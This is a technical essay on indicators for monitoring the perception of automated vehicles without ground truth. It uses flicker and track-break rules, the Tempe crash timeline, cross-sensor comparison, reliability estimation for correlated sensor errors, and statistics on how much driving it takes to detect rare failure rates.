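Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, question the use of rules about labelled objects. They argue that turning sensor data into statements about such objects requires extra learned software, which is often brittle. Their monitor applies temporal logic directly to embeddings, the numerical summaries a network computes from its input. They tested it on robots that handle objects, not on vehicles. In a safety case, a rule about embeddings would also be harder to link to a claim that an assessor can read.

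### How often an alarm is a real error

Kang and colleagues addressed the same problem by adapting assertions from software testing, which are short checks that raise an alarm if a value is impossible. Their model assertions check the output of a neural network. By default, they allowed each object in a video at most one appearance or disappearance within a chosen time window, so an object that appears, disappears and appears again within the window breaks the rule. None of the assertions they tested needed more than 60 lines of code.

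They ran the rules on video of a street at night, using a detector trained on still images. For each rule, they drew 50 alarms at random and checked by hand whether the detector had made an error. It had in 96 per cent of the alarms for flickering objects and 88 per cent of those for objects that appear only briefly. The remaining alarms came from mistakes in linking boxes between frames. With samples of 50, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 86 to 99 per cent and 76 to 95 per cent, respectively.

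Some of the errors had confidence scores around the 94th percentile of all boxes. A developer who monitored only for low confidence, another of Koopman's signs of surprise, would have missed them. Kang and colleagues also used the alarms for training. They retrained the detector on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker rule, using labels that software had corrected from neighbouring frames. Mean average precision rose from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100.

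These results are strong evidence that flicker usually involves an error in some frame. They do not show how many errors occur without flicker, and they come from vehicles filmed on a street, not pedestrians seen from a moving vehicle. The standard for a real error is also much lower than in the fictitious fleet's claim. If a car vanishes for one frame, the alarm counts as correct, even though a tracker could easily bridge the gap. If the fleet has 40 broken tracks and 2 late tracks a day, at most 5 per cent of the breaks can belong to late tracks, even if every break involves some detection error.

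More recent work suggests that using several frames modestly improves the prediction of detector errors. *TRIM* (2026) monitors a 3D object detector by analysing the network's internal activity over several frames. It does not measure the stability of tracks, so it is only indirect evidence about flicker. When the monitor was set to catch 80 per cent of errors, its false alarm rate was 50.2 per cent, compared with 53.5 per cent for the same monitor using single frames. The false alarm rate was 24 per cent when the monitor was set to catch 50 per cent of errors, and 76 per cent when it was set to catch 95 per cent.

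The proxy in the earlier calibration example also had a sensitivity of 50 per cent, but its invented false alarm rate was 0.1 per cent, about 240 times lower than that of *TRIM*. The comparison is rough because *TRIM* looks for different errors, most of which are probably much more common than late tracks. Still, a fleet monitor that raised false alarms in 24 per cent of encounters would produce 48,000 a day, far too many for the developer to review.

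None of these studies measures whether a fleet's rate of track breaks or flicker rises when the fleet starts to miss more pedestrians. A developer who wants to use either rate as a proxy for missed pedestrians has to calibrate it against reviewed encounters.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was driving itself at about 71 km/h with an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found from the software's records that radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

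| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the test vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates several times between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
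| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It could not calculate a speed from the one position it had left, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the class was still the same a moment later, the software had a short history again and added the typical goal of a vehicle or bicycle, which was to follow its lane. Both predictions were wrong because the woman was walking across the lanes, which her earlier positions would have shown if the software had kept using them.

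If the software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might have predicted her crossing from her observed speed. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The crash also had causes outside perception. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was designed to hold back braking for one second to guard against false alarms. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down towards her phone. The vehicle hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

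A fleet operator that counted only late or broken tracks could have missed the problem. The system first detected the woman when the vehicle was more than 100 metres away. The vehicle needed about 60 metres to stop, assuming a one-second response time and braking at 5 m/s². The NTSB writes that the system continued to track her until the crash, and the vehicle reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The sign of trouble was that the system changed her classification at least seven times in about four seconds. A rule that counts two such changes within half a second as flicker would have recorded it by about 3.8 seconds before the impact.

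Such a rule could have helped on earlier drives. If the software had changed its classification as often when it passed other people with bicycles, the developer could have noticed the pattern before anyone was hurt and checked what the rest of the software does when a class changes. The rule would not have helped the vehicle identify what was in front of it, and an SPI is not meant to trigger the brakes.

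After the crash, ATG changed its software to keep using an object's earlier positions when the object's class changes. ATG replayed the sensor data with newer software and reported that this version would have classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and started to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The newer version also contained other changes, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of the retained history. The result suggests that the same amount of flicker can be more or less dangerous depending on the software that uses the object list. A developer who makes a similar change has to recalculate the limit for class changes, even if the number of changes stays the same.

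### Gaps that prediction bridges

A tracker that bridges gaps in detection prevents many broken tracks. The developer has to check whether the bridged gaps cluster on particular types of object, because an average rate can look harmless even when the misses occur together. In *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics*, Koopman considers the same kind of correlation important for errors by outvoted sensors.

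Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames and the tracker deletes a track after five consecutive misses. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in five given consecutive frames is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But if each miss has a 70 per cent chance of being followed by another, perhaps because the pedestrian is standing in front of a dark hedge, that probability is 0.1 × 0.7⁴, or 2.4 per cent, which is about 2,400 times higher even though the average miss rate can still be 10 per cent.

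If misses were independent, only 1 per cent of gaps would last three frames or more, compared with 49 per cent in the clustered case. The developer can therefore detect clustering without ground truth by looking for an excess of long gaps, provided the vehicles record the length of each gap and not just the total number of missed frames. The record should also include gaps that were too long to bridge and ended in a break, since these are the longest.

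Gaps can also cluster by type of person or by place. Suppose 2,000 of the fictitious fleet's encounters each day, or 1 per cent, contain a long bridged gap. If half of these involve wheelchair users, who account for 1 per cent of all encounters, then half of the encounters with wheelchair users contain a long gap, compared with about 0.5 per cent of the rest. To discover this, the developer would probably need people to review a sample of the gaps, because the software may have no class for wheelchair users.

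Long gaps in detection are risky even when the track survives. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 0.6 metres in a 0.4-second gap, and the predicted position will usually be close enough. In a two-second gap she covers 3 metres, which can take her from the pavement into the lane. If she turned just after the last detection, the track would continue in her old direction.

### Unstable tracks without a defect, and stable errors

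Occlusion and crowding break tracks even when perception works as well as its sensors allow. Suppose the fictitious fleet has 0.04 breaks per track-hour on quiet streets and 0.4 in crowds. With 5 per cent of its track-hours in crowds, the overall rate is about 0.06, within the limit of 0.08. If a summer festival raised that share to 20 per cent, the rate would rise to 0.11 and violate the SPI even though the software had not changed. Separate limits for quiet and crowded streets would avoid this false alarm.

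Indicators should still count some track breaks that involve occlusion. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025), a survey, describes losing track of temporarily hidden road users as a major safety risk. If a child walks behind a parked van, for example, the vehicle should expect her to reappear.

The same survey recommends smoothing the output over time, because jittery detections can make a vehicle drive erratically. Smoothing makes sense for control, but it can hide the signs a monitor needs. In the ten-frame example, a tracker that bridges one-frame gaps would remove the first flicker. If it also reported the most common class from the last five frames, it would label the object a pedestrian throughout and remove the second flicker too, even though the detector had made the same three errors. Developers therefore need to apply flicker rules to the unsmoothed output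 and save it, since many systems may otherwise discard it.

Smoothing can also turn a brief error into a lasting one. If the detector misclassifies a pedestrian as a cyclist in three of five frames, the smoothed output is "cyclist" throughout. A network that is consistently wrong produces no flicker. The long-lasting phantom car that Kaul and colleagues describe was such an error. In another of their examples, nothing in a detection system's output matched a real car in the test vehicle's lane for about 16 seconds.

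If the perception system never detects a pedestrian, none of the four indicators changes. The only trace of the pedestrian may be an echo or a few lidar points that the system never turned into an object.

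## Disagreement between sensors

If the camera never detects a pedestrian, its output contains no broken track or flicker to reveal the miss, but the lidar or radar may still detect her. Vehicles can record such disagreements without ground truth. Developers can use them to work out which sensor errs and how often, as long as the sensors rarely make the same mistake together. The comparison requires a separate object list from each sensor, so if a system pools the raw data before detection, the developer must run an additional detector for each sensor.

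### Matching objects from different sensors

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, compare the camera, lidar and radar lists of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in a driving simulator. For each pair of sensors, they go through these steps:

1. Pair the two outputs that are closest in time.
2. Keep only the objects that lie in the area both sensors cover and within 5 metres of a drivable lane.
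3. Count the objects. If the numbers differ, at least one sensor has missed an object or reported a phantom.
4. Pair the objects so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible.
5. Compare the partners. A distance of 2.5 metres or more indicates a wrong position, and different labels indicate a wrong class.

The count in step 3 can hide errors. Suppose the camera misses a pedestrian on the left pavement and reports a phantom on the right, while the lidar is correct. Both lists contain one object, so the counts match. Step 4 then pairs the phantom with the real pedestrian, and step 5 produces a position error of several metres. The developer learns that something is wrong, but mistakes a miss and a phantom for a position error. Leaving objects unpaired when they are far apart would reveal both errors.

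The positions also have to refer to the same coordinate system. A lidar that points one degree off places a pedestrian 50 metres ahead about 0.9 metres too far to one side. The camera usually estimates distance less accurately than the lidar. An error of 10 per cent moves a pedestrian at 40 metres by 4 metres, which exceeds the limit of 2.5 metres. Antonante and colleagues mention an alternative by Liu and Park, who project the lidar points onto the camera image and check whether the detected objects coincide there. This mainly compares directions, which a camera measures well.

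### Differences that are not errors

Sensors can disagree because they measure at different times. If the vehicle and an oncoming car each travel at 50 km/h, they approach each other at about 28 m/s. A camera image that is 0.1 seconds older than the lidar sweep puts the car 2.8 metres further away, even if both sensors measured correctly. The developer can correct this by moving each object's recorded position forward by its speed times the time difference. Antonante and colleagues do so when they compare outputs from successive moments. If a sensor supplies no speed, they use the average speed for the object's class and adjust the position limit to allow for the uncertainty.

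Differences in field of view are easier to handle, because the developer knows where each sensor points. The front camera in the simulated car covered 50 degrees. At 10 metres ahead, its view extended only 4.7 metres to either side, so it could not have detected a pedestrian 6 metres to the side. A lidar on the roof may also have a view over a parked car that blocks a radar in the bumper. The developer should exclude such cases from the error count.

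Range is harder, because it depends on the weather. Suppose a lidar normally detects pedestrians up to 80 metres away and fog reduces this to 30. If the software lowers the expected range accordingly, it no longer counts a disagreement when only the camera detects a pedestrian at 50 metres. The indicator would then improve as perception got worse. To avoid this, the developer can count disagreements within the range the safety case assumes, whatever the weather.

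Excluding areas that only one sensor covers also removes some protection. In one simulated test, a deer crossed the road, and the radar detected it but the camera did not. The comparison raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only about 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. For a few metres, the camera and the lidar both missed it, so their lists agreed and the alarm stopped. The alarm resumed when the deer came back into the radar's view. Antonante and colleagues suggest a test that takes into account that an object is probably still there after it leaves one sensor's view.

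They repeated the scenario ten times, varying the time of day and the weather. The first alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms. These runs show that comparing sensors can give ample warning when one of them is wrong, but ten runs of a single scenario are weak evidence of the false alarm rate in traffic.

### Majority votes

Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a German paper on how to demonstrate the reliability of perception, treat fusion as a vote. The planner receives an object only if at least k of n sensors report it. With three sensors, the choice of k has these effects:

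| Votes required | Sensors that must report the same phantom before it reaches the planner | Sensors that must miss a real object before the planner loses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the lidar and radar detect a pedestrian but the camera does not, a two-vote rule still passes the detection to the planner. The fused result is correct, and the rule marks the camera as wrong, which adds one to Koopman's count of outvoted sensors. If the camera and lidar both miss the pedestrian, they outvote the radar, and the rule marks the radar as wrong even though it was right.

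Voting among sensors can greatly reduce the testing needed to demonstrate safety. Berk and colleagues take a hypothetical target of one safety-relevant error per billion hours. Showing this directly would take about 2 billion hours of driving without such an error. If three sensors err independently and the majority decides, each sensor can make about 1.5 errors per 1,000 hours and the system will still meet the target. The developer could demonstrate that sensor error rate in roughly 1,000 hours. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, also note that this strategy is especially efficient when the subsystems operate independently.

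Sensors often don't fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several fail at once for the same reason. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) names low-reflectivity objects and strong gusts of rain as possible causes. The cause can also be in the software. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two classifiers trained on similar data that report the same wrong label.

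Berk and colleagues describe the dependence with a correlation coefficient:

ρ = (c − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability that a sensor errs and c is the probability that it errs when another sensor has already erred. If the errors are independent, c equals p and ρ is 0. If the sensors always err together, ρ is 1. For small p, ρ is roughly equal to c.

Even a small correlation removes most of the advantage. In their model, with ρ = 0.01, each sensor may make only about 3.4 errors per 100 million hours, a limit some 46,000 times stricter than with independent errors. Testing would again take tens of millions of hours. The 2018 paper predicts only weak dependence between sensors that use different physical principles, and therefore a clear reduction in test effort. Test effort does fall at ρ = 0.01, since the limit for each sensor is still about 34 times looser than the limit for the whole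 system, but even weak correlation can make a 1,000-hour test far too short.

In the earlier example of the fictitious fleet, each of three sensors misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian about 0.6 times a day. With ρ = 0.01, the same model gives about 6.5 times a day, well above the 2 failures that the safety case permits. But encounters in which exactly one sensor misses the pedestrian fall from about 599 to 587 a day, so a developer who counted only these outvoted misses would see a slight improvement.

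### Estimating what two sensors both missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second sample. If 10 per cent of the second sample carry marks, the first catch was probably about 10 per cent of all the fish. The method is called capture-recapture, and a developer can apply it to objects by treating two sensors as the two catches. Suppose the fleet's camera and lidar produce these counts:

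| | Camera detects | Camera misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Lidar detects** | 9,870 | 80 |
| **Lidar misses** | 30 | unknown |

If the two sensors err independently, the camera has the same chance of detecting an object whether or not the lidar detects it. The ratio of detections to misses is therefore the same in both rows, and the unknown number is

80 × 30 / 9,870 ≈ 0.24

The developer would conclude that the two sensors together missed almost no objects. The counts also give an error rate for each sensor. The camera missed 80 of the 9,950 objects that the lidar detected, or 0.8 per cent, and the lidar missed 30 of the 9,900 that the camera detected, or 0.3 per cent.

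If a common cause hid 20 more objects from both sensors, the three known counts would not change, so the estimate would still be 0.24, about 80 times too low. Collecting more data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

Such dependence can arise because some objects are harder to detect than others. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pedestrians appear during gusts of rain, and that each sensor misses half of these and 1 in 1,000 of the rest, with independent errors within each group. About 25 pedestrians go undetected by both sensors, almost all of them in the rain, but applying the formula to the pooled counts gives an estimate of only 0.12. If the developer analyses the rain separately, both sensors detect 25 pedestrians, only the lidar detects another 25, and only the camera detects another 25. The formula then gives the correct estimate, 25 × 25 / 25 = 25.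 Separate estimates for rain, darkness and distance can therefore remove much of the bias, but only for conditions that the vehicles record.

Matching errors and phantoms also distort the result. If the software fails to match ten objects that both sensors detected, each is counted once as a camera miss and once as a lidar miss, and the estimate rises from 0.24 to 90 × 40 / 9,860, or about 0.37. A lidar phantom looks like a real object that the camera missed. Data from two sensors alone is not enough to tell phantoms from misses, so the developer has to remove the phantoms by other means or add a third sensor.

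### Three sensors and the latent-class model

A latent-class model includes both kinds of error. Berk and colleagues apply it to a limited area around the vehicle. The latent, or hidden, class is whether the area contains at least one object at a given moment. Each sensor either reports an object there or does not, so three sensors can produce eight patterns of reports.

Let q be the share of moments with an object in the area, d the probability that a sensor reports an object that is there, and f the probability that it reports one that is not. If the sensors err independently within each class, the expected share of moments in which the camera (C) and the lidar (L) report an object and the radar (R) does not is

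q × d(C) × d(L) × (1 − d(R)) + (1 − q) × f(C) × f(L) × (1 − f(R))

The other seven patterns have similar formulas. The developer then looks for the values of q, d and f that best reproduce the observed shares. How much the data can establish depends on the number of sensors:

| Sensors | Independent frequencies | Unknowns if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |

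With three sensors, the eight shares add up to 100 per cent, so only seven can vary freely. The seven unknowns are q, three detection probabilities and three false alarm probabilities. Estimating them uses all seven free shares and leaves none to test whether the errors are independent, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the model is right.

Suppose a pedestrian is present in 50,000 of 100,000 moments. A common cause hides her from all three sensors in 1,000 of these. In the other 49,000, each sensor misses her independently 1 per cent of the time, and there are no phantoms. In the data, the 1,000 hidden moments look the same as moments without a pedestrian. The model would therefore fit the data perfectly with a pedestrian in 49,000 moments and a miss rate of 1 per cent for each sensor, but the true miss rate is about 3 per cent. The model would also estimate that two or more sensors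 missed the pedestrian in about 15 moments, but the true number is about 1,015.

Berk and colleagues developed the method in two journal articles, *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (2019) and *Exploiting Redundancy for Reliability Analysis of Sensor Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles* (2020). Their 2018 overview allows for dependent errors by adding dependence parameters to the model. In it, they estimate all the parameters with Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with prior assumptions. They state that the method finds the correct error rates as long as the dependence model is adequate, and they illustrate this with simulated data for which the true rates are known.

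With three sensors, adding even one parameter leaves eight unknowns to estimate from seven frequencies. A Bayesian calculation still produces an answer, but the prior assumptions determine part of it. Five sensors leave 20 frequencies for estimating or testing some forms of dependence. If a common cause hides a pedestrian from all five, however, they still cannot distinguish that case from an empty street.

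Later work moved from simulation to real sensor data. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* applies the method to an area observed by five sensors and compares the results with a reference based on high-resolution lidar and human labels. This test is more demanding than a simulation that follows the model's own assumptions. The reference could still miss some of the same objects as the vehicle's sensors, such as dark surfaces that reflect little laser light. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) pursues the same aim for field tests.

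The 2018 overview lists dependence between different sensor technologies among the unsolved problems. It also states that the distribution it uses to derive sensor requirements cannot represent certain extreme forms of dependence. A developer who uses such an estimate in a safety case therefore has to justify the dependence model with other evidence, such as human-reviewed encounters.

### Finding the faulty module

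To repair a perception system, a developer needs to know which part failed, and a single disagreement does not show this. Antonante and colleagues therefore combine several comparisons. Their simplest method looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain every failed comparison. Suppose the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar, which agree with each other. A camera error alone would explain this, as would matching errors by the lidar and the radar. The method identifies the camera as faulty, as a majority vote would, because that explanation requires only one fault.

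Such comparisons can identify only a limited number of faults. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapts a 1960s theory about computers whose processors test each other. A system is t-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module when at most t are faulty. This requires at least 2t + 1 modules, each tested by at least t others, and enough connections between groups of modules. Three sensors can therefore identify at most one fault, and identifying any two faults takes at least five sensors.

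Five modules are not always enough to identify two faulty ones. Suppose they form a ring in which each tests only the next. Module 5 reports that module 1 is faulty, and all the other tests pass. Module 1 may be the only faulty one, but because a faulty module's tests are unreliable, it may also have wrongly passed a faulty module 2. The developer can identify the faulty module in this ring if there is at most one.

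In the 2022 study, the monitored system consists of the three sensors' detectors and the fusion software. Antonante and colleagues distinguish 16 possible faults in these modules and their outputs, and they use 18 comparisons. The number of simultaneous faults that the comparisons are guaranteed to identify depends on how reliable each comparison is:

| Assumption about a comparison | Faults identified with certainty |
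|---|---|
| It fails whenever at least one of the two outputs is wrong | 5 |
| It may pass if both outputs are wrong | 3 |
| It may pass even if only one output is wrong | 0 |

The second assumption allows for common-cause failures, such as two sensors missing the same pedestrian. The third describes the tests that the paper considers easiest to build in practice, and the paper's smallest-set method relies on it in the experiments. The guarantee does not hold under this third assumption, which is the most realistic.

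The paper also tests methods that learn from labelled examples how reliable each comparison is. The method that identified faults most accurately uses a factor graph, a network of probabilities from which it calculates the most likely combination of faults. The paper compares it with a simple rule that always blames the less reliable of two disagreeing modules, in an order the researchers chose: radar first, then fusion, lidar and camera. The data came from ten simulated scenarios, including a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck, an overturned truck and two turkeys on the road. The table gives the accuracy for comparisons at single moments.

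| Task | Factor graph | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Identify faults in outputs | 96.7% | 94.7% |
| Identify faults in modules | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Identify both kinds of fault | 93.3% | 92.4% |
| Detect that any fault is present | 76.7% | 89.1% |

The factor graph is only slightly better at identifying faults, and it is clearly worse at detecting that something is wrong, because it sometimes treats a failed comparison as a false alarm. The high accuracy figures also count many absent faults that the method correctly did not report. The paper gives the factor graph a recall of 67 per cent, so it missed about a third of the faults present. Its precision was 85 per cent, so about one in seven of the faults it reported did not exist.

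Comparing two successive moments as well as different sensors improved the results slightly, to 93.6 per cent for both kinds of fault. The precision of the best method for outputs rose from about 90 to 97 per cent. These figures may be optimistic for public roads. The test set contained only 165 moments, and the training data came from the same scenarios.

The simple rule may be enough for a fleet indicator, since the developer mainly needs a count of disagreements that changes when perception gets worse. The more elaborate method is more useful afterwards, when engineers must decide whether to examine the camera software or the fusion. Both methods are fast enough, because the factor graph needed less than a millisecond for each moment.

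### Logging joint failures

Koopman's list of possible SPIs calls for a log of joint failures, which can provide evidence against the safety case's assumption that failures are independent. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics* gives the general reason for collecting this kind of data, which is that a hazard the developer expects to affect one vehicle in the fleet every hundred years may occur every day.

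A joint failure of two sensors can be detected if the third one works. Suppose a fleet's radar reports a pedestrian in an area that all three sensors cover, but the camera and lidar report nothing. Either the radar has produced a phantom or the other two have missed someone. People can review the recordings to find out which, perhaps using later frames in which the pedestrian is closer. At one minute each, reviewing 300 such lone detections a day takes five hours. A developer who lets a majority vote discard lone detections as phantoms will lose this evidence of joint failures.

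The next step is to compare the confirmed joint failures with the number that independence predicts. For the camera and the lidar, this is

camera miss rate × lidar miss rate × number of encounters

If two sensors each miss 1 in 1,000 encounters and their misses are independent, 200,000 encounters a day would produce an average of 0.2 joint misses a day, or 6 in a 30-day month. The developer could set a limit of 10 a month, which independent misses would exceed by chance in about one month in 23. If the sensors' misses had a correlation of 0.01, there would be about 65 joint misses a month, so one month of data would be enough to refute independence.

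Separate counts for each pair of sensors also help engineers find the cause. If the camera and the lidar both miss a pedestrian 65 times a month, and each other pair does so only about 6 times, engineers should look for something that affects light but not radio waves, such as spray or dirt on a shared window. If all three pairs exceed the prediction, the cause may be a shared component, such as a faulty clock that makes the software compare measurements from different times. To help identify such causes, the log should include the weather, the place, the type of object and the software version.

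The log will not contain encounters in which all three sensors miss the pedestrian, unless they detect her later at close range. If the sensors' errors were independent, all three would miss a pedestrian about once in 14 years across the fleet. With a correlation of 0.01 between the errors, the model of Berk and colleagues gives about 17 such misses a year.

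## How much driving it takes to detect a rare failure rate

Confirmed failures, such as late tracks and joint misses by two sensors, are so rare that their weekly count varies widely by chance. The developer needs enough encounters to tell a real change in the failure rate from this variation.

### Chance variation in rare counts

The standard model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which applies if failures occur independently and at a constant rate. If the developer expects μ failures in a period, the probability of exactly k failures is

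e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

The expected number μ is the failure rate times the number of encounters. If the fictitious fleet fails at exactly its limit of 1 in 100,000, μ is 2 a day. The formula then gives a probability of 14 per cent for a day without failures, or about one such day a week, and 5 per cent for a day with five or more, or about one every three weeks. Both would be normal even if nothing had changed.

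A Poisson count with mean μ has a standard deviation of √μ, so the scatter shrinks relative to the count as driving accumulates. For a mean daily count of 2, the standard deviation is about 1.4, or 70 per cent of the mean. At the same rate, the mean annual count is 730 and the standard deviation is about 27, or 4 per cent of the mean.

A test based on such counts can raise a false alarm when the failure rate has not changed, or miss a real increase. Its statistical power is the probability that it raises an alarm when the failure rate has risen to a specified value. A false alarm probability of 5 per cent and a power of 80 per cent are common choices and are used here.

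### What a record without failures can support

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) for small p. The developer can calculate the rate at which a clean record would have had a probability of only 5 per cent:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 encounters, the developer needs about 300,000 encounters without a failure. The 95 per cent confidence means that a fleet with a rate above the limit would complete that many encounters without a failure at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the claim has a 95 per cent probability of being true.

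The fictitious fleet completes 300,000 encounters in a day and a half, but at one minute per encounter, human reviewers need 625 eight-hour shifts to check them all. A fleet that only just meets the limit will almost certainly not pass. Even a fleet with a true rate of half the limit would average 1.5 failures in a sample of this size, and would have a 22 per cent chance of having none. If the sample contains one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the developer needs about 470,000 encounters. With two failures, the 3 becomes 6.3.

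### Detecting an increase

The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about 1/2, almost regardless of the average count. The developer can use this to calculate how long it takes to detect a higher failure rate.

1. Let μ be the expected number of failures at the baseline rate. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, the developer sets the alarm level 1.645 standard deviations above the baseline, at √μ + 1.645/2 on the square-root scale.
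2. If the rate rises by a factor r, the average on this scale rises to about √(rμ). For a power of 80 per cent, it has to be 0.842 standard deviations above the alarm level.
3. The difference between √(rμ) and √μ therefore has to be (1.645 + 0.842) / 2, which gives

μ = (2.49 / (2 × (√r − 1)))²

For a doubling, this is about 9. The alarm level is 3.82², or 14.6, so the developer raises an alarm at 15 failures or more. The exact Poisson probabilities are 4 per cent for a false alarm and 79 per cent for detecting the doubling, so the approximation works well even for such a small count.

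| Increase in failure rate | Baseline failures needed | Days if people find every failure | Days if a proxy catches half and people review each alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Twofold | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 50 per cent | 31 | 15 | 31 |
| 20 per cent | 170 | 85 | 170 |
| 10 per cent | 650 | 325 | 650 |

The last column assumes that the proxy keeps catching half of the failures. The table applies only to a single test against a fixed limit. A developer who repeated the test every 4.5 days to check for a doubling of the failure rate would get about three false alarms a year. Comparing the current rate with last month's count instead of a fixed limit takes about 18 baseline failures in each period, because both counts vary by chance.

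The same formula shows how much time a developer saves by counting late tracks instead of collisions. If one late track in 1,000 leads to a collision, then at baseline rates the fictitious fleet would take 4.5 days to record nine late tracks and more than 12 years to record nine collisions.

### Kalra and Paddock's calculation

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND. They asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they were safer than human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The answer depends on what the developer wants to show:

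- 275 million miles without a death would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is no higher than the human one. This is the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.
- 8.8 billion miles would measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20 per cent, which takes about 96 deaths.
- 11 billion miles would show that a fleet with a 20 per cent lower death rate is safer, with 80 per cent power. If the rate were only 5 per cent lower, it would take 215 billion miles.

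A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive the shortest of these distances and about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone. They considered their figures optimistic because they treated the human death rate as exactly known, although it is an estimate and changes over time.

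Fleets have grown considerably since then. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet would take about 16 months to drive 275 million miles and about 54 years to drive 11 billion. Measuring the rates of less severe outcomes takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20 per cent lower rate of reported injuries would take 161 million miles, and at least one fleet has now driven further than that.

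### What the published mileage shows

Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. Compared with its benchmark for human drivers, it had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives these reductions as 841 and 55 crashes, respectively.

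The differences imply that Waymo had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, and about 3 serious ones where they would have had 58. With 3 events, the 95 per cent Poisson interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction in serious crashes is between 85 and 99 per cent if the benchmark is right. A few events are enough to establish a difference this large, but not to detect a change from 95 to 93 per cent.

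The benchmark for human drivers is an estimate. Clubic explains that Waymo derives it from police reports and corrects the human injury figures by 32 per cent, because drivers do not report every minor crash. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At the 2013 death rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the same mileage, but that rate is a national average that includes motorways and other roads unlike those Waymo uses.

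The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently analysed about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. It also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, at 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). To make the counts comparable, IIHS had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22 per cent of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles met that standard, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not have to disclose comparable mileage.

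This is strong evidence that Waymo's vehicles crash less often than human drivers on the roads they use, but weak evidence about perception, because the totals cover crashes from all causes, including other drivers. If a developer improved its braking while its perception got worse, the crash rate might still fall.

### Using evidence from before the drive

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out what the developer knew before the road tests. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge through a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before testing. But when the tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of this distribution, and developers can rarely justify that shape in detail.

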